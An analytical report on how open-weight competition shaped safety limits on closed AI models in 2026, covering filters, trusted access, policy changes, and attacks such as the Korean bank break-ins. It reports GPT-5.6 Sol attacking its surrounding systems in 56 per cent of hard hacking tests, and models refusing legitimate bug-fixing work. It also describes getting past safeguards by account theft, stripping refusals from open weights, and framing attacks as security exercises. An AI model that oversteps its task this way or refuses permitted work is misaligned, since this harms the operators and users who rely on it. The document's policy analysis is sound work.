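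A limit's cost to the developer also depends on which customers it affects. Suppose the developer has 1,000 customers, each paying $2,000 a month, and its filter costs 30 biology firms $1,000 a month each and everyone else $20. If customers leave when the filter costs them more than $300, the developer loses the 30 firms and $60,000 a month, or 3 per cent of its revenue. It could keep them by cutting their price by just over $700, but if it had to offer everyone the same price, the cut would cost about $700,000 a month. It would do better to let them go, or to vet them and lift most of the limit for them alone. Trusted access programmes therefore make commercial sense even for a company that cares nothing about safety. A limit on people who bring in little revenue, such as fraudsters, costs even less to keep.

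For each extra dollar that a closed model's lead in quality is worth, its developer can tolerate another dollar of loss from safety limits. The developer can therefore keep stricter limits just after a big advance than a year later, when open-weight models have caught up.

Some buyers may also pay for safety, which would offset the sales an AI company loses by keeping a limit. They are most likely to do so when the safeguard protects them. A business that uses an AI agent has good reason to pay for a monitor that stops the agent from damaging its systems. It has little commercial reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from making a pathogen, because it faces the same risk whichever model it buys. Competition is therefore likely to erode limits that protect the public sooner than limits that protect customers.

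A developer also has other reasons to keep a limit. A disaster could bring lawsuits and harsh new laws, and the people who run the company may not want to help cause one. The developer will keep an unprofitable limit if these reasons matter more to it than the lost sales.

### What did Anthropic change in Fable 5?

Anthropic relaxed one limit by releasing Fable 5. In April 2026, it had judged models of this class too dangerous to release to the public. By June, Goldman reports, it was confident that new safeguards would keep the dangerous skills from people who would misuse them. Just over a week before the release, Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The planned sale gave it an obvious reason to want a popular new product on the market, but the timing alone doesn't show that the filing affected the decision.

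The limit on AI research stayed hidden for about a day after the release. Anthropic had estimated that it would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic, so the blocked requests themselves could hardly have cost the company much revenue. But the people who protested had influence with other customers, and they included safety researchers who usually side with the company. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would now limit its help with the AI part of Alzheimer's research.

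Anthropic had hidden the safeguard partly for speed, according to a company statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a robust one takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. After the change, flagged requests visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives for a while. It accepted more wrongly blocked requests to regain users' trust. Anthropic kept this category of refusals, though Willison thought it should have dropped them entirely.

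Anthropic did narrow its biology filter. It had made the filter very broad at launch so that it could release the model to everyone else without waiting weeks or months for a more precise one. If competition made Anthropic hurry, the first effect was a stricter filter. Anthropic later consulted experts and retrained the filter on revised rules. In its own tests, the August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent.

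Most of that benefit went to people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and to doctors. The retrained filter still generally blocks research that could be used for good or harm, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic promised drug developers vetted access instead of starting with them. If it had mainly wanted to keep valuable customers, it would probably have put them first, because they lose far more from a blocked request than someone asking about a rash.

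### Why did OpenAI tighten its cyber limits?

Open-weight models have come closest to closed ones in hacking, so that is where competition should have loosened limits first. OpenAI tightened them.

Critical is the highest danger level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might qualify. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its trial-and-error training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also delayed parts of Astra's release and restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September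 as its first model at the Critical level, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Astra had stricter safeguards than its predecessor. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Astra refused a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Members of the Daybreak Blue tier were to get access later.

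OpenAI expected these measures to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", because they could interrupt long tasks that had nothing to do with security. A ChatGPT user might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but for a business connecting through OpenAI's programming interface, the task would stop. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If a developer passed on a cost like that to the firm in the example, and computing made up half of its $2,000 monthly bill, the firm would pay $200 more a month. That is two-thirds of the loss it could tolerate once the better open-weight model had appeared.

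OpenAI acted mainly because Astra was more capable and other OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, although the company told reporters that it wasn't merely reacting to the attack. Losing customers to competitors would have been a reason to do the opposite.

But Astra's large lead also made it less risky for OpenAI to tighten its limits. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 had scored 54. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again built working exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Security firms that needed this level of skill couldn't get it from an open-weight model, even if OpenAI's filters annoyed them. The episode therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would tighten its limits if it had only a narrow lead.

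Some of the new safeguards also protect the customer. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and tested whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. A company that gives an AI agent access to its network would probably pay for a model that is less likely to attack it.

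OpenAI placed stricter limits on access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it describes in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as a tool for finding and fixing exploitable flaws. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the model went first to a small number of approved customers because of fears about misuse. It succeeded on 48.5 per cent of ExploitGym tasks, up from 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*.

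GPT-6 Cyber costs twice what Astra did at launch, so OpenAI can earn more from security firms that its ordinary filters would otherwise drive away. This revenue makes the filters easier to keep, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to approve more applicants. If OpenAI lowered its approval standards, the limit could weaken without any public change to the rules.

### Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause?

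Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The original 2023 version listed levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its protections fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a third version without the promise to pause.

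Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a measure that would be best if every developer adopted it is impractical for one to adopt alone. If one developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it weakened the promise before competition forced it to choose.

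Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also created a bad incentive. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed a danger threshold, it could have to add very expensive protections or even pause, so it had a reason to decide that the model had not crossed it. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026), a spokeswoman also gave Time magazine a political reason for the change, saying that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, while talk of safety had gained little traction at the federal level.

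So Anthropic made this change partly because it feared falling behind other frontier developers, not because of competition from cheaper products. Its argument would be the same if no open-weight models existed, although cheaper rivals could strengthen it by reducing the income that pays for research.

The revision affected future protections more than current ones. Williams and Freund, in an analysis for the research group GovAI, stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. Whatever its rivals do, it still promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include classifiers and controls on who may bypass them, but this promise doesn't cover hacking. Anthropic now only recommends, for the whole industry, the much stronger security that would stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights.

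Anthropic's old promise had always had exceptions. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. In 2024 it widened the exception to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but that people could easily think it had bound itself.

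Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they think dropping the promise to do so makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action from regulators. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that if Anthropic faces a collective action problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

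That seems right about the promise itself, since the exception applied exactly when keeping the promise would have been expensive. But the revision is also the clearest statement from a leading developer that it won't accept a very costly limit alone. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, and in August the company held back training for weeks while it strengthened them. This suggests that a firmer rule can still have some effect, though OpenAI has not yet had to wait long enough to lose its lead.

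### Can a rival's release lower the standard?

OpenAI's framework contains an exception similar to the one in Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

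Open-weight models expose a weakness in the last condition. Users of GLM-5.3 can remove its safeguards, so OpenAI could loosen its own a great deal and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk then becomes the main constraint. But the more dangerous the models that people can already download, the easier it is to argue that one more adds little risk. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year with existing models, then four closed developers each loosen a filter, and each change adds two more attacks. Each developer could reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they would add eight attacks a year.

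OpenAI didn't rely on this exception to release Astra. It said Astra's safeguards met the framework's normal standard. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so the exception may change.

As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic's old policy started from a high standard that the company could lower if rivals didn't match it. The current policy starts from a lower standard, which rises under certain conditions. Three of its commitments depend on what competitors do, and two of those concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate the work of a large team of top researchers.

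| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

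The word "all" limits the second commitment, because one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from it. A developer that publishes its weights would find it hard to argue that catastrophic risk is contained, so the commitment might never apply if an open-weight developer were close behind. Anthropic says it might delay in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

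The hardest test of a limit in 2026 came from the Pentagon, not from cheap models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a federal court's opinion. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

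Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that this caused a $200 million contract to collapse. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

Hegseth met Amodei on the day Anthropic published its revised safety policy, but the company said the two events were unrelated. The policy deals with catastrophic risks and the dispute was over contract terms, which supports the company's account.

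Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The government could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The Department could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

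In a separate case on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Department's use of a 2018 procurement law to exclude Claude (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Department's information systems, whether the Department or a contractor put it there, posed a national security risk. Anthropic was considering its options, according to Stanciuc (*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). After the ruling, the company still had its two bans in place and remained without the Department's business.

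In the switching model, the Department's loss from the limits was very large, even if Claude blocked few requests, because the Department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses were allowed. Claude's quality delayed the break but didn't prevent it. During the negotiations, a defence official told Axios "we need them, and we need them now", as quoted in TBPN Digest. The Department's alternatives were other companies' closed models, which could replace Claude more easily than an open-weight model could.

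The government also threatened to tell its suppliers to stop doing business with Anthropic, which ordinary customers can't do. A bank that dislikes a usage policy can withdraw only its own business. Anthropic kept the bans even though it risked losing far more than one contract, which is strong evidence that a company can keep a limit at a known cost.

Anthropic's refusal is weaker evidence about limits in general. The company had already conceded other military terms, so it was defending the two restrictions it cared about most. The refusal may also have won it customers who valued the stand. Anthropic's share of the businesses that Ramp tracks was still rising in July, although many other things could explain that. Anthropic's bans also don't apply to whichever supplier the Department uses instead.

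### Which changes did competition cause?

The table groups the year's main changes by what happened to each limit. A developer gates an ability by offering it only to vetted users.

| Limit | When | Result | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | February | Dropped | Expected competition at the frontier |
| Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons | February | Kept | The company's own commitment |
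| Anthropic's two bans on military uses | February to September | Kept | The company's own choice, against government pressure |
| Withholding models of the Mythos class | June | Narrowed for the public, with fuller access gated | New safeguards, perhaps with commercial pressure |
| Fable 5's limit on AI research | June | Kept, but made visible | Public criticism |
| Fable 5's biology filter | August | Narrowed, with professional research gated | A better classifier |
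| OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Astra | September | Tightened | Greater capability and the Hugging Face attack |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Gated | Greater capability |

The table leaves out the US export order that interrupted access to Fable 5 in June, because the government imposed it.

Only the dropped promise has a documented link to competition, and that competition was between frontier developers. OpenAI tightened its limits on hacking even though an open-weight model had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Anthropic narrowed its biology filter when nobody had shown that an open-weight model could replace a closed one in that field. If the companies had made these changes because they were losing customers to open-weight models, they should have loosened their limits on hacking before those on biology.

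This is evidence against a large effect so far, but it comes from a short period. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only at the end of August, and Astra widened the gap again within days. The evidence also covers only two companies, both of which present themselves as careful. Outsiders might not notice if a company loosened a limit, because it can change how readily a classifier blocks requests without announcing the change. The public learned of Fable 5's hidden safeguard only because Anthropic disclosed it.

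Researchers could look for unannounced changes by sending the same harmless and harmful requests to each closed model every week. If a model began answering more of both soon after a strong open-weight release, that would suggest a looser filter. If it answered more of the harmless requests but still blocked the harmful ones, a better classifier would be the more likely explanation.

Competition from open-weight models has had a much clearer effect on prices than on limits. OpenAI cut the price of two models within two weeks of Kimi K3's launch. In the switching model, a customer will tolerate another dollar of loss from limits for each dollar off the price. Closed developers can keep cutting prices while their costs are falling or their margins are wide. Otherwise, loosening a filter becomes a cheaper way to keep a customer than cutting the price again.

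## How much harm does a limit prevent when an unrestricted model exists?

A limit does little good if the people it blocks can do the same thing with another model. By September this had become a serious problem in hacking, because GLM-5.3 could build exploits about as well as the model Anthropic had withheld in April. Limits on closed models still stop people who can't or won't switch, and withholding the April model gave defenders months to repair some software. How much harm this prevents is uncertain, mainly because nobody appears to have measured how many attackers switch.

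### Calculating the harm averted

Let b be the share of harmful use that a limit blocks, s the share of blocked use that moves to a substitute, and e the substitute's effectiveness compared with the restricted model. The share of harm averted is

b × (1 − s × e)

If 100 attempts would each do one unit of harm with the restricted model and b is 0.9, the limit blocks 90 of them. If s is 0.8, 72 of the 90 continue on another model and 18 stop. If the substitute is half as effective, the 72 do 36 units of harm, so the limit prevents 90 − 36 = 54 units. If the substitute is 95 per cent as effective, they do about 68 units, and the limit prevents only about 22.

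Displacement, s, is 80 per cent in both cases, but marginal risk differs. Marginal risk is the harm that the restricted model would add to what people could do without it. As a share of total harm, it equals the part of the formula in brackets, 1 − s × e, and the limit can remove at most that share. The table shows the share of harm averted when the limit blocks 90 per cent of attempts.

| Share of blocked use that moves | Substitute 50% as effective | 75% as effective | 95% as effective |
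|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72% | 63% | 56% |
| 80% | 54% | 36% | 22% |
| 100% | 45% | 23% | 5% |

A better filter can't make up for a good substitute. If s is 0.8 and e is 0.95, a perfect filter would avert 24 per cent of the harm, and one that misses a tenth of attempts would avert 22 per cent.

The formula gives the right answer only if s measures harm instead of people. Suppose a filter blocks 80 amateurs, who would each have done $1,000 of damage, and 20 professionals, who would each have done $50,000. If the amateurs all give up and the professionals all switch to an open-weight model, 20 per cent of the people have switched, but they account for 93 per cent of the damage. The people best able to run an open-weight model are probably also the most dangerous, so counting people would overstate how much harm limits prevent.

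The two terms also tend to rise together, because more people will bother to switch as the substitute improves.

### How much do the limits block?

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, b was 0.915 for GPT-6 Astra's limits on hacking, close to the 0.9 in the example. But that figure is per request, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 91.5 per cent chance of refusal, the chance that five attempts would all be refused is only 64 per cent. Repeated attempts also make the developer more likely to notice and close the account, so the true figure for a persistent attacker could be higher or lower.

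Attackers can also steal access by using someone else's account to run AI models, which is called "LLMjacking". CrowdStrike (2026), an American security firm, describes a case in which the thieves sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. An identity check does little against someone who has taken over a verified customer's account. The case also shows that some criminals still want hosted models enough to steal access to them.

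### Which models do attackers choose?

The published cases include both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) described a group of Korean-language ChatGPT accounts whose operators sought help with malware, phishing and stealing login credentials. A year later, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) found that a group attacking several high-value targets had used DeepSeek and another commercial model. Axios reported that researchers at the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack may still have used a closed model, because an agent is the software that directs a model, and an open-source agent can run on a closed one.

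We can't tell from these cases what share of attackers use each kind of model. OpenAI can find misuse only on its own service, and an attacker who self-hosts a model leaves no records with any AI company. The known cases therefore probably understate the use of open-weight models.

The best-documented case is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the break-ins exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that about 25,000 of them were Shinhan Bank customers, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits leaked, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. Park (2026),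 in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, found that demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell by 20 trillion won, or 3 per cent, in 11 days, though some of that money might have moved without the attacks.

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (7 October 2026) reports that the attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that automates break-in tests. ARTEX has no language model of its own and connects to outside models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

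The attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a cheap model from a developer known for open weights, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a closed model from xAI, in a supporting role through Claude Code. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, but users can connect it to other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) says it is unclear which model powered the attacker's other Claude Code sessions. In one of them, the attacker asked where people sell stolen Korean data, and press reports say that Claude received the question. If another model received it, Anthropic's limits on Claude could not have blocked it.

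This is evidence that a criminal can do serious damage with models that have weak limits or none. It isn't evidence of displacement, because these accounts don't show that the attacker tried a stricter model and failed. The attacker may have picked DeepSeek for its price, and was evidently willing to use a closed model too. Still, switching models in a tool like ARTEX takes little more than a change of settings, so s is probably high for people who use such tools.

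The case also suggests that attackers don't always need the most advanced skills. South Korea's financial regulator admitted that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike thought the attack was significant because AI let one person hit many targets in a very short time. If a bank's defences are weak enough for an attacker to get through with a cheap model, limiting a much stronger model won't protect it.

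### How good is the substitute?

The harm a limit prevents depends on how close the unrestricted model comes to the restricted one. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56, which puts e at about 0.89. With b at 0.9 and s at 0.8, a limit on Mythos Preview would then avert about 26 per cent of the harm. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent and Astra 100, so e would be 0.54 and, with the same b and s, a limit on Astra would avert 51 per cent. These are rough illustrations, since benchmark scores don't measure damage and different teams ran the tests. But they show how a closed developer can restore some of a limit's value by moving further ahead of the unrestricted model.

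In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes Firefox's code, so anyone can see a security fix before the update reaches users. The time in between is called the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model only information that was public when each version came out. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer.

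Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards interfered, not even those of Z.ai, which made the model. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but an attacker could describe it the same way.

The low price doesn't include the preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including experiments and building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and didn't break into it. An attacker targeting Chrome would have found GLM-5.3 a poor substitute for a model that could break into it.

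Mythos Preview had shown a similar skill about five months earlier. Anthropic reported that the model built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox repairs, and 8 from 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose code isn't public. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest Windows exploit took 5.7 hours to build. GLM-5.3's six out of six doesn't mean it was better, because it could choose among several repairs in each Firefox version, while Anthropic counted each repair separately.

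The ability to turn security patches into exploits matters because most attacks use flaws that the software's maker already knows about but some users haven't yet patched. People outside research labs seem interested in automating this work. In November, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had found an AI framework designed to do so.

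So far, less damage has been publicly reported than these results might suggest. Epoch AI notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and no catastrophe followed its release. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI could still filter requests and ban accounts. An absence of attacks using GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, would be better evidence. Blanco's article *GLM-5.3* cites Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model in the month since its weights came out. But the next day CrowdStrike published a report that named GLM-5.3 among the South Korean attacker's models.

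### What did the delay buy?

A limit that later becomes useless still prevents harm in the meantime, and it gives defenders what the UK's AI Security Institute calls "preparation time".

Suppose defenders repair 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. After a five-month delay, 59 per cent of the flaws are still there. If they repair 40 per cent a month, only 8 per cent are left. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on how quickly defenders work.

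Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to create such a delay. It said in April that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", as quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to 40 other organisations. Just Security reports that Anthropic also provided $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

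By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, but we can't tell from that count how many repairs reached users before GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August. The title of *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* suggests that repair is the slower step. A company often has to test an update before installing it, and may have to shut a system down to do so. If a partner had found a flaw but not repaired it by September, anyone who found it with GLM-5.3 could still exploit it.

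Mozilla's record is more informative because it counts repairs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, so its monthly rate rose roughly fourteenfold. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla attributes the increase to both more capable models and its own better methods of directing them. Early access therefore doesn't explain the whole increase, but it clearly helped Mozilla remove hundreds of flaws months before anyone could search for them with a comparable open-weight model.

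Yet GLM-5.3 still broke into Firefox in the autumn. Its attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which had either survived the spring repairs or entered the code afterwards. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after Ament and colleagues reported it. A head start lets a software maker fix its backlog of old flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones, and each published repair can show attackers a flaw that is still in users' software.

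Mozilla is probably better than most organizations at using a head start, because it has its own security engineers and can send updates straight to its users. A hospital with old equipment might have gained almost nothing from the same five months.

### What else does a limit cost?

The developer of a closed model can use its records to trace attackers. OpenAI found that activity by Korean-language accounts overlapped with a campaign that a security firm had linked to attacks on diplomatic missions in South Korea. OpenAI could make that connection and ban the accounts because the operators were using its service.

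Pushing such people onto private hardware has a cost that the formula leaves out. Suppose that without the filter, the developer would have used its records to stop a share d of the attacks before they did harm, and that nobody can do this for attacks that move elsewhere. The share of attempts whose harm the filter averts is then

b × (1 − d − s × e)

If d is 0.2, the result falls from 54 to 36 per cent with the weaker substitute, and from 22 to about 4 per cent with the stronger one. With the stronger substitute, the filter would do more harm than good if slightly more of the blocked attackers moved. These figures are pessimistic, because the developer can also learn about a suspicious account from a blocked request. But they are a reason to watch some suspicious users for a while instead of refusing them at once.

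Investigators in South Korea had no such records at first. CrowdStrike learned which models the attacker had used from files left in open directories, and most of the internet addresses that police traced had been used to hide the attacker's location. A more careful attacker might have left much less evidence. The attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, though, which may have kept its own records. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, worries most about attackers who run a model privately and can use it at every stage of a break-in. On that view, a moderately capable private model can matter more than a stronger one that is monitored.

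Limits also block defenders, as Hugging Face discovered during its break-in. Blocked defenders can switch too, so a good open-weight model reduces this harm along with the limit's benefit. But defenders often find it harder to switch. South Korean banks work under network separation rules that restrict their use of outside AI services, and the regulator only began discussing exceptions for security work in June. The attacker had no such rules to follow. If 80 per cent of blocked attackers but only 30 per cent of blocked defenders switch to a model 95 per cent as effective, attackers keep 76 per cent of their ability on average and defenders keep 28.5 per cent. Trusted access programmes are valuable for this reason.

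### Is it pointless to limit American models?

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued in July 2026 that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle" and that such limits only make the United States less competitive. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that he was responding to the Hugging Face case and to a developer who said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs, at a cost of $250, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused.

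In the formula's terms, Sacks is describing a task for which s and e are both close to 1, so the limit prevents almost no harm but still has its drawbacks. If the developer's account is accurate, fixing those bugs was such a task, and the refusals protected nobody and might have left the flaws unrepaired.

The argument is much weaker for tasks that Chinese models can't yet do, which in July included building the most powerful exploits. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3, the model Sacks praised, came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* argued that GLM-5.2 had undermined the case for restricting Mythos, but finding a flaw is only part of an attack. If a developer had lifted its limits on exploits in July because of the Chinese models, it would have given attackers an ability they couldn't yet get from a model they could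 download.

Six weeks later they could download something close to it, and within days Astra was well ahead again. Sacks's argument is therefore best applied to one task at a time, as of a specific date. It supports dropping a limit once an open-weight model does the same task about as well, especially where the limit blocks many defenders. It doesn't support releasing each new ability without limits on the grounds that a Chinese developer will eventually match it, because the limit prevents the most harm in the months before that happens.

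Sacks also overstates how freely Chinese models help. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in US government tests, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. However, the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee estimate that anyone can strip out GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

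### Does openness help defenders or attackers more?

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. In a related argument, Z.ai told Reuters that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools instead of depending on a few closed providers, Baptista and Chen report. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and give them access to its models. Z.ai also says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, though this figure too counts only discoveries.

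Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, according to The Next Web. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. He thinks developers shouldn't publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities.

The two disagree mostly about how fast a defence spreads. Delangue is right that software has an unusual advantage, since one person can find a flaw and a single update can protect every user who installs it. That could favour defenders of a browser that updates itself each week, particularly if its maker keeps repairs private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend. The hospital in Papadatos's example gets the update late or not at all, and an attacker needs to find only one such hospital. Openness may therefore make well-run systems safer and badly run ones more dangerous. Ament and colleagues decline to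 say which effect is larger overall, and no evidence so far settles the question.

Attackers have a clearer advantage in biology. In a statement on Anthropic's website in July, Dario Amodei warned that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Vaccines can't be delivered like software updates, so a five-month delay that lets Mozilla repair hundreds of flaws would be far too short to prepare a country for an unknown virus. A limit on help with biological weapons therefore has to last much longer to be useful.

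Amodei sells closed models, and his forecast about biology is a judgement that he says rigorous testing should check. But he opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, even though supporting a ban would have helped his company most, because the people likely to misuse the models are seldom legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would make harmless customers switch models while attackers kept using the Chinese ones.

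## Can safeguards be built into the weights?

Limits on closed models would prevent more harm if open-weight models carried safeguards that users couldn't remove. Nobody has built such safeguards yet. The most durable method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. On small models, an attacker could undo this for less than $100 in computing. The method also suits hacking much less well than biology.

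### Why trained refusals don't last

A model acquires most of its knowledge from a vast collection of text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Later, refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests but doesn't erase the knowledge needed to answer them. Someone who has the weights can therefore train the model a little more until it stops declining.

The US government's CAISI wrote in its report on GLM-5.2 that safeguards on open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist jailbreaks. The UK government's AISI called refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's trained refusals without removing them, so its results are a lower bound on the help a malicious user could get.

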